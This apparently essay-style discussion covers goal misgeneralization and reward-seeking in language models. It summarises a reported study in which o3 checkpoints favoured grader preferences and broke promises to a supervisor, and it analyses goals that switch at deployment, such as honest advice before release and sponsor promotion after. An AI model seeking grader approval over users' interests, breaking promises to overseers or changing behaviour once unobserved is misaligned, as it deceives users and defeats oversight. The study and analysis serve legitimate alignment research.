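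In every task a language model is trained on, reward goes along with the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. The model might therefore learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their July 2026 paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, presents a way to measure it.

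They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones, while the other learns the reverse. They then measured how much more often the first copy used single quotation marks than the second. If the first does so in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

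Højmark and colleagues applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow as training went on, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two of these rivals.

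They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. This is how often the fine-tuned copies broke the promise:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

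The late model broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87 per cent doesn't mean that the documents taught it to deceive. The 9 per cent is striking because it shows that, late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models that have had safety training may behave differently. The invented preferences were also odd, since few people would expect a company's leadership to care about quotation marks. That oddness could weaken a rival's influence in general, but it would not explain why the grader's influence grew during training. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the influence grew because later models had absorbed the documents better, and found that this did not adequately explain the growth.

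These results are a problem for the hopeful argument because the wrong goal may also involve a natural concept. Højmark and colleagues describe USER, DEVELOPER and GRADER as natural abstractions that any capable model has strong reason to represent. A model could have all three concepts in much the same form as people do and still aim at the grader's approval. GRADER also stays useful after training, since a model can expect to be graded in tests and monitored in use. This weakens the objection that GRADER is less natural than USER because grading ends when training does.

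Such concepts may be convex as well. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that linear probes on its model Claude Fable 5 could be used to separate training environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not. A linear probe has a flat boundary, so to the extent that the probes succeeded, EASY TO CHEAT IN had a convex region. Anthropic also found that suppressing the model's representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests the model was using that representation.

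More varied training, the remedy in CoinRun, may make reward-seeking worse. A habit such as running right earns reward in only some tasks, whereas working out what the grader scores highly earns it in almost all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, even very rare reward-seeking takes over when the training tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raises the diversity needed by about the same factor. This result comes from a simplified model, but it fits the trend in o3.

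### Goals that switch at deployment

A system could also have learned to pursue one goal before deployment (its release for use) and another afterwards. This resembles grue, since every observation from before deployment fits both a goal that stays the same and one that switches.

If A means giving honest advice and B means promoting a sponsor's product, we can describe each case with three numbers, which show whether the system does A, does B and is deployed (1 for yes, 0 for no). A system with the switching goal favours honest advice when it is not deployed, (1, 0, 0), and promotion when it is, (0, 1, 1). It rejects the reverse, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½, ½), so no flat boundary can separate the favoured cases from the rejected ones, as with exclusive-or.

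Deployment therefore cannot change whether honest advice or promotion scores higher under a goal that is a weighted sum of these three numbers. If the weights are a, b and c, honest advice scores a before deployment and a + c afterwards, while promotion scores b and then b + c, so the difference is a − b both times.

This rules out the switching goal only in that space. One hidden layer is enough to get round the problem:

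h₁ = relu(A − deployed) and h₂ = relu(B + deployed − 1)

| (A, B, deployed) | Favoured | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit responds to honest advice before deployment, and the second responds to promotion after deployment. A readout that favours every case with h₁ + h₂ above ½ has a flat boundary, so the switching goal is convex in the new layer.

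Even in the original space, the convexity criterion alone would not exclude the goal. The straight line between the two favoured cases contains neither rejected case, so a convex region can include the favoured cases and leave out the rejected ones. The midpoint shared by the two pairs is a problem only if the rejected cases must also form a convex region, as they do when the boundary is flat. Grue was easier to exclude because real dates and shades lie between any two grue things, whereas no real case lies halfway if a system is either deployed or not.

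A simple goal can produce the same behaviour as a switching goal, so a preference for simplicity in training may not prevent that behaviour. The switching goal in the table is more complicated because it needs two extra units and a feature for deployment, which earn no additional reward in training. But a model that just does whatever its grader rewards will also be honest while the grader rewards honesty, and may stop when nobody is grading. Everything this model favours lies on one side of a threshold on a dimension of how well an action matches the grader's preferences. The late o3 model behaved roughly like this when the documents changed its beliefs about the grader.

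### Maximizing a score

Many goals require a system to do more than stay within a region. Suppose a heating system has learned that 14 degrees is uncomfortable and 20 degrees is comfortable. The widest-margin boundary is at 17, so COMFORTABLE covers everything from 17 degrees up. A system that only has to keep the room comfortable could leave it at 20, but one that maximizes the score that defines this boundary (the temperature minus 17) will make the room as hot as it can.

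Any linear score w·x can increase without limit. Moving from x to x + αw raises the score by α|w|², and a half-space is unbounded in that direction. The highest-scoring point that the system can reach may therefore be very unlike any training case. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall behaved as if it were following such a direction, though its network did not compute the goal as a linear score.

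Many networks rescale the length of their vectors, which keeps activations bounded, but the highest-scoring vector can still be far from the data. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and a concept's training examples point between 40 and 60 degrees away from w. Their scores lie between 0.5 and 0.77. The vector that points exactly along w scores 1, and it is 40 degrees away from the nearest example.

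A bounded region looks like a safer goal than a linear score. If COMFORTABLE means within 3 degrees of a prototype at 20, and the score is highest at the prototype, a system gains nothing by heating the room to 60. The region could also be the convex hull of several archetypes. No experiment seems to have compared systems that maximize a linear score with systems that aim for a bounded region, but some of the drawbacks and gaps are predictable.

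The upper temperature limit came from assuming that the concept extends equally far on both sides of the prototype, since the two training examples contained no evidence that a room can be too hot. If the occupants would be happiest at 24 degrees, the system will never learn this. A bounded region protects against extreme outcomes partly by excluding anything much better than what the system has already encountered.

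The region also has limits only in the dimensions it includes. A faulty boiler could keep the room at exactly 20 degrees while filling it with carbon monoxide. Sotala's rectangle has the same problem, since it sets no boundary along a new dimension.

Finally, the convex region lies in the system's representation space, not in the world. A heating system that warms only its thermometer to 20 degrees has reached the prototype of its goal, even if the room is freezing. Adversarial examples exploit a similar weakness in image networks, and a system that searches for the most typical representation of its goal might find such an input.

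### Values that may have no convex region

This assumes the intended goal is itself a natural, convex concept. According to AISafety.info, any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but some possible goals, such as niceness or respect for property rights, are more plausible candidates. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions but is less sure about human values themselves. People can share the same concept of a forest and still disagree about whether to cut one down.

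*Can we use conceptual spaces to model moral principles?* (2020) reports a survey on Peterson's moral principles, in which 475 students on an engineering ethics course judged how similar moral cases were. In the combined data, the cases for five principles fell into recognizable regions, but individual students differed considerably. Critics had argued that such judgements are subjective and that the question is underspecified, since two cases can be alike in one moral respect and unlike in another. The survey gives some support to the idea that principles can be regions, but weaker evidence that a single set of regions would suit everyone.

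Some goals are not convex on the obvious dimensions. Driving on the left is safe in Britain and driving on the right is safe in France, but driving in the middle of the road is safe in neither. If SAFE had to be convex on road position, a system that learned from both countries would classify the middle as safe. Adding a dimension for whether a car keeps to the same side as the other traffic solves the problem, but someone has to know that this dimension matters.

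Armstrong doubts that there is a single true human utility function (a score for every possible outcome) that a system could discover. People have partial preferences, formed in particular situations, and these often conflict. A concept can also have more than one legitimate successor. The everyday idea of heat, for example, led both to temperature as physicists define it and to the study of how hot things feel. Extending a value to new cases therefore involves a choice, and convexity can guide that choice only for cases that lie between those already settled.

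Moral progress often goes beyond the settled cases. Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he counts as a successful extrapolation even though it went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. Taking the convex hull of the people those writers had in mind would have filled in the cases between one man and another, but would have given no reason to extend the region to women.
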